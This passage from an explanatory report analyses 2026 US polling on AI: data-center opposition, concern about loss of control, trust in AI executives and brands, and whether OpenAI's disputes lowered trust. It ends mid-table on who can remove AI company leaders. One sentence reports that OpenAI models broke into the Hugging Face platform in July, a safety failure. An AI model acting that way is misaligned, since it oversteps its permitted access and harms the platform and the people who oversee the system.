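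Opposition then grew quickly. The share of people who told Annenberg they would oppose new data centers in their area rose from 49% in late winter to 61% in the summer. Opposition rose by almost exactly as much among the 1,241 people interviewed both times, so the increase came from people changing their minds, not from the second survey reaching different people. It rose slightly more among Republicans (from 39% to 54%) than among Democrats (from 57% to 69%).

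Over the same months, the share of people who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change small enough to be chance. Since views of AI as a whole did not worsen, the turn against data centers probably has more to do with electricity bills and local construction than with what the models do. Those concerns are easier to address than most other fears about AI, because a company or a state can change who pays for a power line.

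### Misuse and loss of control

In its September poll, Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight percent were very concerned and 35% were somewhat concerned, which add up to the 73% reported in headlines. A quarter were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

Roser takes the result to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival. That is fair if "risk" includes a small one. Given the stakes, a person could reasonably be somewhat concerned whether they put the chance at one in a thousand or think disaster is likely. The question measures how concerned people are about the possibility, not how probable they think it is. The 38% who are very concerned are a better guide to how many people take the danger seriously.

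Quinnipiac also asked which of two dangers concerned people more. Fifty-two percent chose people using AI to harm humanity, 33% chose autonomous AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) harming humanity, and 12% had no opinion. Respondents were asked to pick only one, so many of the 52% may fear autonomous agents too. The question also didn't specify which people might use AI to cause harm. Respondents could have been thinking of criminals, foreign governments or the AI companies themselves, and someone who fears the companies wants a quite different response from someone who fears criminals.

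Fear of losing control of AI is widespread when pollsters ask about it on its own. In a September SSRS poll for CNN, nearly nine in ten people were more concerned than excited about AI possibly surpassing human intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *AI ANXIETY*. Labow found that about eight in ten adults wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority, with little difference between the parties.

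### Results that complicate the picture

People are using AI more even as they worry about it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of adults used chatbots in February 2026, compared with 33% in 2024, although the question changed slightly. By October, 56% of Americans told Navigator that they used AI at least weekly, seven points more than in December. About a third of those who viewed AI unfavorably reported using it. But between Annenberg's two surveys, the share who had used AI almost every day in the past month fell from 22% to 16%. The increase is therefore clearer over two years than over recent months.

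Frequent users of AI tend to have a better opinion of it. In the summer Annenberg survey, 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 54% of people who had not used it in the past month. Experience may reassure people, or people who dislike AI may avoid it. Young adults do not fit the first explanation very well, because they are among the most frequent users and also the most pessimistic. In Pew's February survey, 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to be bad for society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over.

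People are also more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than about its effect on them. The same survey found that 40% of adults expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years, while 31% expected it to harm them personally. Three in ten said chatbots made them more productive, and 5% said the opposite. Someone who writes reports faster with a chatbot may still think that the country will need fewer people to write reports as chatbots spread.

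Gallup found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then returned to 39% in 2026. The increase from 2025 to 2026 was largest among adults under 30, from 36% to 47%. Pew found almost no improvement on its own question while Gallup's figure was falling, so it is hard to say how much attitudes softened. Quinnipiac also found a later increase. In its telephone polls, the share of adults who expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, and was 53% in September.

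Navigator, a progressive polling project, then found that views of AI had improved. On October 1–5, 46% of Americans viewed AI favorably and 45% unfavorably, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. Much of the shift came from Republicans, whose favorable views rose from 47% to 54%, almost back to their December 2025 level of 55%.

Navigator points out that this shift came weeks after President Trump hosted a summit with technology executives and argued that AI companies should regulate themselves. He may have influenced Republicans, but the effect of a month of alarming news in September may also have faded. A change of four to six points in one month could also be partly chance. The October figures look more like a return to the previous winter's opinion than a new trend, and several more surveys would be needed to show that Americans were warming to AI.

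### How wording and sampling change the results

Much of the disagreement between polls comes from the answers they offer. These four questions all measure general opinion of AI, and all four polls used random samples:

| Poll (2026) | What people judged | Negative | Equal or both | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | AI's increased use in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup, May | Whether AI does more harm or good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
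| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | AI's effect on the country over ten years | 39% | 35% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Harm or good in day-to-day life | 53% | Not offered | 34% |

When a poll offers a middle answer, many people choose it, and fewer choose either of the other answers. Only 9% of Gallup's respondents were positive about AI, compared with 34% of Quinnipiac's. But many of the people who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more good than harm would probably have told Gallup that it does equal amounts of each, so the difference does not mean that Quinnipiac found a more enthusiastic public.

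CNN's September poll shows the same effect on concern. Three-quarters of respondents said that AI's rapid growth left them more fearful and concerned than hopeful and excited. The other 25% felt hopeful, according to News Radio 1410's *Three In Four Americans Concerned About AI Growth* (2026), so there seems to have been no middle answer. If Pew had made its 37% choose a side, somewhat more than half of them would have had to choose concern to match CNN's result. The comparison is rough because CNN's wording was more dramatic ("fearful," "rapid growth") and it interviewed people during a month of warnings.

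Some Americans are both concerned and excited about AI. In March, Quinnipiac asked about each feeling separately and found that 80% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned and 35% were very or somewhat excited. Those figures add up to 115%, so at least 15% of respondents must have been both. A poll that makes people choose between concern and excitement will make the public look more divided than it is.

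Poll results depend as much on who is surveyed as on the question. Quinnipiac dials random telephone numbers, while Pew, Gallup, Annenberg and AP-NORC recruit their panels at random. Many cheaper polls use opt-in panels, which anyone can join, sometimes for small rewards. Some volunteers click through without reading, and people who enjoy online surveys may also use AI more than other people do. Roser left opt-in polls out of his comparison, citing one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to its random panel, the figure was 3%.

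Polls may also cover different populations. Fox News (2026) interviewed 1,001 registered voters on April 17–20 and found that 61% of Democrats and 64% of independents viewed AI unfavorably. Registered voters are older on average than adults overall, and age now affects opinions of AI in complicated ways, so these figures are not directly comparable with Navigator's. The safest way to follow a trend is to compare answers to the same question from the same pollster over time.

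### Concern is not the same as priority

These questions are all about AI alone, so the high levels of concern do not establish that Americans rank it near the top of the country's problems. People can tell an interviewer they are worried about AI even if they had not thought about it for weeks. To learn what matters most to people, pollsters usually ask them to name the most important problem facing the country, without offering a list of answers. Someone who reported being very concerned about AI in every survey described above could still name the cost of living, immigration, health care or another problem instead.

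Americans' concern about AI shows some signs of being less settled than their concern about older issues. Quinnipiac found that most workers do not expect to lose their own jobs to AI, and people tend to give more weight to problems that have already reached them. Many Americans are also unsure which party to trust on AI or trust neither. In Navigator's October survey, 44% gave one of those answers, compared with 26% on jobs and the economy and 20% on immigration.

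## How far do Americans trust the people who run AI companies?

About a quarter of Americans trust the leaders of AI companies at least somewhat. In September 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 3% of adults had a lot of trust in them, 21% had some, 29% had not so much, and 45% had none. By comparison, 34% expected AI to do them more good than harm, which is higher than the 24% with at least some trust in AI leaders, so some Americans who expect to benefit from AI don't trust the people in charge of it.

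Technology executives as a whole get slightly better ratings. From November 16 to 23, the Pew Research Center asked adults how much confidence they had in technology company leaders to act in the public's best interests. Four percent had a great deal, 29% a fair amount, 45% little and 22% none, according to *One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds* (2026). Pew asked this question of a random half of its sample, 1,754 people, and the margin of error was 2.6 points.

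### What the two polls measured

Quinnipiac's 24% and Pew's 33% come from different questions. Quinnipiac asked about leaders of AI companies, while Pew asked about leaders of technology companies, a group that for many people would include the heads of Apple and Amazon. Pew also asked specifically about trusting leaders with the public's interest, whereas Quinnipiac asked about trust in general. Someone might trust an executive to run a company well but not to put the public first.

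The nine-point gap therefore does not show that trust rose between September and November, or that AI executives are exactly nine points less trusted than other technology executives. The difference in complete distrust is harder to dismiss, since 45% of people told Quinnipiac they had no trust at all, about twice the 22% who told Pew they had no confidence at all. AI leaders may well be distrusted more strongly than technology leaders in general, but a pollster would have to ask the same people both questions to be sure.

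A third pollster, Gallup (2026), got a still lower figure in June, when 20% of adults had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in large technology companies. Another 38% had "some" confidence, which Gallup leaves out of its headline number. Quinnipiac counts "some" as trust, and if Gallup did the same, its figure would be 58%.

### How other powerful groups compare

Pew also asked about several other groups in November. Three-quarters of adults had at least a fair amount of confidence in the military, and 71% had it in police officers. The share was 56% for religious leaders, 52% for journalists and 38% for business leaders. *Key finding* (Ludwig, 2026), Pew's summary, describes confidence in technology leaders as lower than confidence in the other groups. But the full results put elected officials at 32%, one point below technology leaders, so the two groups are effectively tied for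 last.

In 2019, three years before ChatGPT, Pew Research Center's *Why Americans Don’t Fully Trust Many Who Hold Positions of Power* reported that Americans had the least confidence in members of Congress and technology leaders. Gallup's June figures also showed low confidence in most of the institutions that might hold a company to account. Seventeen percent of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in newspapers, 17% in the criminal justice system, and 9% in Congress.

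Some of the distrust of AI executives is therefore distrust of powerful people generally, which makes it a less damning judgment of how Altman or Zuckerberg has behaved. But it also means the public has little confidence in the elected officials who could supervise them.

### Executives most people have never heard of

Most Americans cannot rate the less famous AI executives. Navigator Research asked for opinions of four executives in October. The last column below excludes people who gave no rating.

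| Executive | Favorable | Unfavorable | No rating | Unfavorable, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 36% | 56% | 8% | 61% |
| Mark Zuckerberg | 27% | 53% | 20% | 66% |
| Sam Altman | 13% | 22% | 65% | 63% |
| Dario Amodei | 6% | 12% | 83% | 67% |

Among people who had an opinion, the four men are about equally unpopular. Musk's unfavorable rating is much higher than Amodei's mainly because more people know who he is.

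The figure for Amodei is rough, since fewer than one in five respondents rated him. Those who did probably follow AI news more closely than most people, so his ratings could rise or fall if he became as famous as Musk. Altman is better known, but about two-thirds of the public are still unfamiliar with him, three years after his dismissal and return made headlines around the world.

Musk's ratings also vary greatly by party. Among Republicans, his favorable rating was 31 points higher than his unfavorable one, but among all Americans it was 20 points lower. Even among Republicans, Zuckerberg's unfavorable rating exceeded his favorable one by 12 points. Both men were already unpopular in early 2025. *How Americans view Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg* (Sakla, 2025) reported that 54% of adults had an unfavorable view of Musk and two-thirds had an unfavorable view of Zuckerberg.

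Young adults were much harsher in August, when the broadcaster CNBC and the research company Generation Lab surveyed more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34. The pollsters listed nine executives and asked, "Who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" Large majorities chose "don't trust" for all nine, according to *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026).

TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026) gives the share of young people who chose "trust" for each executive. Satya Nadella of Microsoft ranked highest, with 35%, followed by Altman (31%), Musk (30%) and Zuckerberg (29%). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, came next, ahead of Sundar Pichai of Google (26%) and Amodei (24%). Palantir's chairman, Peter Thiel (21%), and its chief executive, Alex Karp (19%), ranked lowest. Palantir sells data-analysis software to the military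 and immigration authorities.

The question offered only two answers, so people who had never heard of Amodei could not say so. If young adults know him no better than the people Navigator interviewed, at most 17% of them could have had a real opinion of him, yet about 76% answered "don't trust." At least 59 of those 76 percentage points would then have come from people who did not know who he was. Some of the 24% who said they trusted him would not have known who he was either.

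The true effect is probably smaller, because young adults may know AI companies better than older adults do. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) found that 59% of adults under 30 had heard of Anthropic's Claude, compared with about half of older adults. But recognizing a chatbot is much easier than recognizing the chief executive of the company that makes it.

"Don't trust" can mean two things. One person may think Amodei is dishonest, while another may have no reason to trust a stranger who controls a powerful technology. The second attitude is sensible, and a pollster may want to measure it. It is also much easier to change, because the person has not judged anything Amodei has done.

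The CNBC results are most informative about Musk and Zuckerberg, whom nearly everyone can judge. About 70% of young adults did not trust either of them. The order of the other names is less meaningful, because Altman's seven-point lead over Amodei could reflect fame as easily as character. Fame does not fully explain the ranking, since Nadella came first and is much less famous than Musk, though some respondents may have been rating Microsoft rather than Nadella himself.

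Asking about leaders as a group avoids this difficulty because respondents do not need to recognize a name. Quinnipiac does this, as does YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), a November question about "the leaders of major AI companies." But someone who can name only Musk may answer with him in mind, so a low score for "AI leaders" could depend heavily on the two or three most famous ones.

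### Companies do better than their leaders

Americans view AI companies and their products noticeably more favorably than the people who run them. The polling firm Morning Consult continually asks online panels whether they trust particular brands to do the right thing. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives the results for March and April 2026 as "net trust", the share who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it.

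| Brand | Trust a lot or some | Trust not much or not at all | No opinion | Change in net trust, April 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | 38% | 15% | 47% | +6.0 points |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | −2.2 points |
| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | −5.0 points |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | +1.4 points |
| xAI | 9% | 11% | 80% | −5.5 points |

More people trusted than distrusted each of these brands except xAI, even though Quinnipiac found that three-quarters of adults have little or no trust in AI companies' leaders. Several things could explain the difference. Morning Consult lets people say they have no opinion, and many do. People also know the products far better than the executives. In Verasight's survey, nine in ten adults had heard of ChatGPT and 83% had heard of Gemini, which also benefits from belonging to Google. Someone a chatbot has just helped with homework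 or a spreadsheet may be thinking of that help when asked whether they trust the brand.

The positive scores are also less impressive than they look, because Americans trust most consumer brands they have heard of. Morning Consult sorts the brands it tracks into 198 categories. After adjusting for how well known the brands are, it ranks AI as the tenth most distrusted category, slightly behind hard seltzers and prescription medicines. xAI is the fifth most distrusted of nearly 3,200 brands.

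Morning Consult asked more directly about leaders in a separate survey of 1,048 adults on May 6. Only 12% agreed that AI companies' leaders are "generally credible and trustworthy." But only 28% agreed that the companies "are run by people who are not trustworthy," so at least 60% agreed with neither statement. Agreement was low for every statement, including the most popular criticism, that AI products have been used to spread misinformation (39%). Even so, many of the people who tell Quinnipiac they have little trust in AI leaders may not firmly believe that those leaders are dishonest.

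Respondents complained slightly more often about conduct than about character. A third said AI companies dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about risk, and 31% said the companies put profit ahead of the public good. A company could address two other complaints without replacing its chief executive. Just 13% of respondents said AI companies are upfront about the limitations and risks of their products, and the same share said the companies respond quickly when those products cause harm.

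Trust also varies a lot with income. When Morning Consult asked who could be trusted to use AI responsibly, AI companies had a net score of +11 among people earning at least $100,000 and −22 among those earning less than $50,000. People with high incomes may have more to gain from AI, through their jobs or their investments, and less to fear from losing work.

Young adults are especially wary of companies. Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026) found that 79% of people aged 18 to 29 do not trust businesses to use AI responsibly, the highest share of any age group. This is only indirect evidence about AI companies, because the question covers all businesses, including a bank or supermarket that uses someone else's model. Morning Consult found that average net trust in AI brands was also lower among Generation Z, whose oldest members are in their late twenties, than among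 millennials, the generation before them (4 points versus 18). CNBC's 18-to-34 age group includes members of both generations.

### The party divide

Republicans now think better of most AI companies than Democrats do. The Axios Harris Poll 100 ranks the reputations of the 100 companies most visible to Americans. OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026). Republicans also rated Meta and Nvidia higher than Democrats did, by a growing margin. Anthropic, which was new to the ranking, had a partisan gap of only one point.

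Anthropic ranked 15th overall and OpenAI 68th, but 73% of Americans told Morning Consult they had no opinion of Anthropic. A little-known company can have an excellent reputation among the people who know it, who are often customers or enthusiasts. Anthropic's high rank is therefore weak evidence that the wider public trusts it.

John Gerzema, chief executive of The Harris Poll, told Axios (2026) that for a decade large technology companies had seemed more progressive. He now sees a cultural divide over "whether AI is a benefactor or a 'broligarchy.'" Morning Consult found a similar divide in April, when average net trust in AI brands was about 18 points among Republicans and 7 among Democrats, the widest gap since its series began in January 2025.

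The parties have also switched places on the technology itself, as they did in Pew's surveys. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026). By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans were.

The reversal matters for accountability because elected officials tend to respond to their own voters. An executive whom most Republicans like has less to fear from a Republican Congress, even if he is unpopular nationally. But the parties differ much less over regulation. In the Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI, which means many people who are confident in AI still want someone to supervise it.

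### Whom people trust instead

Americans would rather have outside experts regulate AI than leave it to the companies. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in October to pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI. Nearly half (48%) chose independent experts from outside both government and the AI industry. A third chose a new federal agency for AI, similar to the Food and Drug Administration, 21% chose an international organization, and 21% chose AI companies. Seventeen percent trusted none of the options.

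The experts have a clear lead but did not reach a majority, even though respondents had three choices. "Independent experts" also sounds attractive partly because it is vague, so respondents don't have to think about who would appoint or pay these experts, or what would happen if a company ignored them. Experts start with an advantage over politicians, since most Americans trust scientists to act in the public's best interests (Kikuchi, 2026, *Americans’ confidence in scientists*). But many AI experts work for the companies they would have to judge.

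Young adults in the CNBC survey were more evenly split. Forty percent said the federal government must set the rules for AI, 36% preferred an independent expert body, and 8% wanted no regulation. Navigator offered a new specialist agency as an answer option, while CNBC asked about the federal government itself, so the results are not directly comparable. Both suggest that people who distrust the companies do not agree on who should set the rules.

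Americans agree more readily on the principle of outside checks. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of adults supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. In answering, respondents did not have to choose who would write or enforce the standards.

Neither political party has won much trust on AI. Labow reports that in September, 23% of adults trusted the Democratic Party more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republican Party more, and 39% said neither could be trusted to do a good job. Only 31% approved of how President Trump was dealing with AI. Navigator found a larger Democratic advantage in October, when 32% trusted Democrats and 23% trusted Trump and Republicans.

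Polls that don't offer a "neither" option make voters seem much more decided than they are. In April, Fox News asked registered voters which party would handle AI better, and 51% said the Democrats and 46% said the Republicans.

Trust in the government to regulate AI also depends on who is in office. The Washington Times reports that in a 2025 Pew survey, 44% of Americans had a lot or some trust in the United States to regulate AI well, while 47% had little or none. Among Republicans and Republican leaners, whose party held the White House, 54% had at least some trust, compared with 36% of Democrats and Democratic leaners.

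The federal government scores even worse on trust to use AI responsibly. In Morning Consult's May survey, its net score was −28, the lowest of 16 groups, compared with −14 for AI companies. Yet Navigator's respondents were more likely to want a new federal agency to regulate AI than to leave the job to the companies. A person may reasonably fear what the government would do with AI, such as mass surveillance, and still not want companies to police themselves.

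People also have different ideas about how AI companies could earn trust. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, thinks the industry "needs to give people a reason to welcome AI." In August, Just Capital (2026), a nonprofit that surveys Americans about how companies should behave, found that 55% thought a pause in AI development would increase their trust in AI models. People who used AI every day were more likely than others to say that a pause would greatly increase their trust in both the models and the companies. These are predictions, and people are often wrong about how they would react. But the daily users' answers are a reason to doubt that useful products alone would earn trust, since these people already use AI the most.

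## Have the disputes lowered public trust?

There is little evidence that the fights over control of OpenAI lowered public trust in AI companies, although commentators often assume they did. Opinion of AI had mostly worsened before Musk's lawsuit came to trial, and it changed little afterwards. But pollsters rarely asked about trust at the right times, so they could have missed a small effect.

### What commentators claimed

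The day after the jury found that Musk had sued too late, The Washington Times wrote that opinion of OpenAI had soured partly because of its turn toward profit. Axios wrote that the trial had "cemented a growing public fear" that money, power and personal rivalries drive the people building AI. It added that public trust in AI was "nosediving" and that AI was less popular than either the war in Iran or Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

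The Lowdown's blog post *In OpenAI-Musk Trial, Altman, Musk and AI Were All Tarnished* (2026) went further, saying that when later polls asked people whether they trusted Altman, Musk or any other AI executive more, the overwhelming answer was "none of the above." The post appeared two days after the verdict and did not name any of these polls.

Axios put the trial and the fall in trust side by side, and readers could easily connect them, though it did not quite say that the trial caused the fall. Its comparison with the war shows that AI was unpopular in May. To blame the trial, one would also need to know that AI or its makers had become less popular since April, and that nothing else explained the change.

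### What would show that a dispute lowered trust

The simplest evidence would be answers to the same poll question from just before and just after a dispute. The two polls need to be close together because other news also affects the answers over several months.

Comparing OpenAI with another company helps with that problem. If trust in OpenAI fell six points during the trial and trust in Google's AI fell five, the trial probably lowered trust in OpenAI by about one point. But this method misses any damage the trial did to trust in the whole industry, which is what Axios was describing.

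The strongest test would be an experiment that randomly assigned some people to read about the dispute and others to read about something unrelated, then asked both groups how much they trust AI companies. Because the assignment is random, any difference between the groups beyond sampling error must come from what they read. But an experiment makes people read news that many of them would otherwise have skipped.

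### After Altman's dismissal in 2023

No pollster seems to have measured trust in Altman or OpenAI just before the board dismissed him without warning. A week after his return, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for regulation, surveyed 1,238 registered voters online. The institute's *New Poll* reports that 59% said the turmoil increased the need for government regulation of AI and 13% said it reduced that need. Daniel Colson, who runs the institute, said the episode had made it "abundantly clear to Americans" that they could not rely on private industry to govern AI.

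The poll does not show that anyone changed their mind. A person who had wanted regulation since ChatGPT's release could still say that the turmoil made it more necessary. The question was also about regulation, which people can favor without having lost trust in a company.

Longer trends don't suggest lasting damage either. Concern about AI in Pew's surveys barely changed after the dismissal, and Gallup (2026) found that fewer people in 2025 than in 2023 thought AI did more harm than good. But these questions are about the technology, so trust in OpenAI could have fallen without affecting the answers.

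### Before and after the trial

Verasight surveyed 2,000 adults about Altman and Musk on April 21–23, just before Musk's trial began. Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026) reports that 28% had an unfavorable opinion of Altman, 18% had a favorable one, 24% were neutral, and 31% were not familiar with him. Its *Americans have a negative view of Elon Musk* (2026) reports that 47% viewed Musk unfavorably, 34% viewed him favorably, and only 2% were unfamiliar with him.

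Verasight does not seem to have repeated the questions after the verdict. Navigator's October poll is the nearest substitute, but it did not report a neutral answer, so the first two rows below count only people with a favorable or unfavorable opinion.

| Measure (2026) | Before the trial | After the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Unfavorable to Altman | 61% (Verasight, April) | 63% (Navigator, October) |
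| Unfavorable to Musk | 58% (Verasight, April) | 61% (Navigator, October) |
| Expect AI to have a negative effect on the country | 42% (Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March) | 39% (same pollster, June–July) |
| Expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives | 55% (Quinnipiac University Poll, March) | 53% (same pollster, September) |

None of these figures moved by more than three points, and two of them improved. The table is imperfect evidence, though, because the rows about Altman and Musk compare results from different pollsters, and the other two are about AI, not the companies. Opinion might also have dropped in May and recovered by the autumn. But Quinnipiac's figure had risen 11 points in the year before the trial, so most of the decline in opinion that commentators noticed in May had already happened.

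Two YouGov polls were well timed to detect a change in trust, but the results YouGov highlighted were about AI itself rather than the companies. On May 9–11, during the trial, most people said AI was developing too fast, and pessimists outnumbered optimists two to one (YouGov's *Trump's approval falls to Biden levels, AI concern remains high* (2026)). In a poll that began on May 29, after the verdict, more people expected AI to hurt the economy than to help it (YouGov's *Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more* (2026)).

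Morning Consult's daily polling of Americans about AI brands could probably show whether the disputes lowered trust, but the brand figures in its published report stop at the end of April, just as the trial began. According to Laughlin, average net trust in ten AI brands rose from about 6 points in January 2025 to 12 that October, then fell to 8.5 in April 2026. Trust in the brands was therefore falling before the trial, though it was still higher than in January 2025.

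"Nosediving" better describes trust in AI itself. In Morning Consult's May 6 survey, 36% of adults said they did not trust AI at all, up from 27% the previous August. The trial had begun by May 6, but the survey cannot show whether the increase came in the trial's first week or in the eight months before it.

In the same data, OpenAI's net trust fell by 2.2 points in the year to April 2026, while the search company Perplexity, which had nothing to do with the dispute, lost 5.4. Musk's lawsuit was pending throughout that year, and OpenAI completed its disputed restructuring during it. The comparison is rough, but if these events had hurt OpenAI badly, it should have done clearly worse than its competitors.

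The seven brands whose owners were not parties to the lawsuit lost an average of 0.8 points, 1.4 points less than OpenAI. That difference is too small to mean much, because even with Morning Consult's largest monthly samples, of about 5,000 people, the margin of error on OpenAI's change would be roughly three points.

### The summer incidents and Altman's standing among young adults

In July, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. People might reasonably take this safety failure more seriously than a quarrel between founders over control, but no poll appears to have measured trust in OpenAI right before and after the news. Quinnipiac polled in March and September, before and after both the trial and the break-in, and found no increase in the share of people expecting harm.

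The CNBC survey in which young adults ranked Altman second of nine executives for trust came in August, three months after the trial and shortly after the break-in. Pichai and Amodei, who had no part in the trial, ranked below him.

Young adults rated Altman no lower than executives who had stayed out of court, even though his lawyers had just spent three weeks defending him against former colleagues who questioned his honesty. This suggests that the trial did not ruin his reputation, but it does not rule out a smaller effect. Sixty-nine percent said they did not trust him, and without an earlier survey using the same question, nobody can say whether that share was lower in April.

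Altman's second place is also uncertain, because he, Musk and Zuckerberg were within two points of one another and the margin of error for a sample of about 1,000 is around three points. Gizmodo put distrust of Altman at about 75%, which would place him level with Pichai and Amodei. TechSpot and Wilkins both give figures that put him second, so their figures are probably right.

### Other explanations for distrust

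Few people follow corporate governance, which limits how much any boardroom fight can change national opinion. In October, only 35% of Americans could give a favorable or unfavorable opinion of Altman. If the trial had moved one in ten of them from favorable to unfavorable, that would be a large shift within this group, but it would raise his unfavorable rating among all adults by just 3.5 points, which a typical poll could easily miss. The trial may therefore have damaged Altman's reputation among people who followed it without changing national survey results much.

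Job fears affect far more people. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) reports that 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to take away jobs over the next two decades, up from 61% in 2024. Among people over 65, the share rose only five points. Over roughly the same period, young adults became much more negative about AI in general. In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 27% of 18- to 34-year-olds believed they or someone they knew had lost a job to AI. Research suggests the true share is lower, but the belief can damage trust even when it is mistaken.

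Data centers are another plausible cause of lower trust, because local opposition to them grew quickly during 2026. People who blame a technology company for higher electricity bills may well trust its leaders less, regardless of who is on its board.

Some of the distrust also predates these companies' products, as Pew's 2019 ratings of technology leaders showed. The disputes cannot have caused that earlier distrust, but they may have given people who were already suspicious a new reason to remain suspicious.

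Politics probably explains some of the recent change. According to Laughlin, average net trust in AI brands fell by about five points among Democrats between October 2025 and April 2026 but barely changed among Republicans. A dispute about a charity's mission would probably bother people in both parties.

The Washington Times reports that in the Axios Harris poll, 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats. The partisan gap widened for OpenAI, but it also widened for Nvidia, Meta and TikTok, which had not been through a dispute like OpenAI's. That suggests a cause common to the industry, such as its closeness to the Trump administration.

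None of these explanations has passed a strict test either, because the evidence for them is mostly timing. But they fit the timing better than the trial does, and people can notice what they describe without reading about corporate law.

### What scandals in other industries show

There appear to be no published experiments on how news of OpenAI's disputes affects trust. The closest research is on scandals in banking and social media. In *Banklash*, Culpepper, Jung and Lee tested whether news of bank scandals makes people want stricter bank regulation. They surveyed 27,673 people in six countries in early 2020. They then invited them to a second survey and randomly assigned those who took part to read one of several articles based on real news reports.

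In the United States, some participants read about Wells Fargo's predatory treatment of its customers. A control group read about the ordinary business of Office Depot, an office supplies chain. Participants then gave their views on six statements, including one that executives who take excessive risks should face jail. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 1 to 5, where 5 meant the most support for regulation.

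The study tested five versions of the scandal story, some of which mentioned politicians or a particular victim. Across the six countries, each version raised the average score by between 0.10 and 0.13 points. The average would rise by 0.10 if one reader in ten moved up a full point and the others did not move. A positive article about a bank and its chief executive had no detectable effect.

The researchers repeated the experiment later in 2020 with different banks. The overall effect was 0.06, about half as large as before, and the effect in the United States, where the story was about Goldman Sachs, was not significant. They attributed this partly to the "fevered electoral climate" that September. The presidential campaign may have left American readers with little attention for banks.

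News about a technology company had a larger effect. *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, 2026) reports a 2023 survey of 3,986 people in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Some read an article about the 2018 Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained private data on as many as 87 million Facebook users. The others read about an ordinary retailer. The scandal article raised support for regulating technology companies by 0.32 points on a five-point scale among Americans and by 0.10 points in Britain.

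Readers on the right changed their views about as much as readers on the left. Across the four countries, strong support for regulation among centrists and conservatives who read the article rose from 36% before the experiment to 50% after it. American readers also rated technology regulation 0.55 points more important to them personally. The article made people much angrier, and the researchers concluded that this anger produced most of the other changes. That is plausible but harder to prove, because they randomly assigned which article people read but could not randomly assign how angry people felt.

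Culpepper and Lee's book *Billionaire Backlash* (2026) argues that scandals like these can change policy by activating "latent opinion," meaning views that people hold but rarely act on. One of its cases is the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform of 2010. According to Prospect, the book argues that the financial crisis alone was not enough to produce a strong law. Congressional hearings then gave people who had been vaguely unhappy with banks somebody to blame. *The Art of the Shitty Deal*, also by Culpepper and Lee, says the hearings made Goldman Sachs and its chief executive, Lloyd Blankfein, "the face of finance."

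Like these scandals, OpenAI's disputes involved famous people, embarrassing private messages and a charge of betrayal, but they lacked victims with whom most people could identify. Wells Fargo mistreated its customers and Facebook exposed its users' data, whereas the people who complained about Altman were directors, colleagues and his richest former donor. People might be angrier about the break-in at Hugging Face, or about a chatbot that harmed a child.

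Musk's involvement makes a shared reaction less likely. Karpf's review of *Billionaire Backlash* notes that the book's argument depends especially on scandals that do not fit party lines. Culpepper and colleagues make an exception for scandals involving politically active chief executives, and Musk is one of the most politically active in the country. Many Republicans like him and many Democrats do not, so people could choose a side in his lawsuit without thinking much about OpenAI.

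The Facebook experiment also suggests why another dispute might add little to existing distrust. The views of people who were already angry at large technology companies shifted by about 0.13 points, compared with 0.32 among people who were less angry, and most Americans already have little trust in the leaders of AI companies.

These experiments also measured support for regulation, not trust. In the bank study, the researchers asked about trust only before anyone had read an article. News of a dispute could make people want stricter rules, or care more about the rules they already wanted, without changing their already low opinion of the executives. The trial may have had this effect, and polls about trust would not have detected it.

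## Can directors, trustees or shareholders remove an AI company's leader?

Normally only the board can dismiss an AI company's chief executive, even one the public distrusts, and people who buy shares on the stock market have almost no influence over who sits on it. At Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, founders hold enough votes to choose the directors. A charity appoints all of OpenAI's directors. Anthropic, which listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026, divides the choice between its founders and a group of trustees.

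| Company | Chief executive | Who chooses the directors | Who could replace the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (four) and the founders (three) | The board, if the trust's four directors agree |
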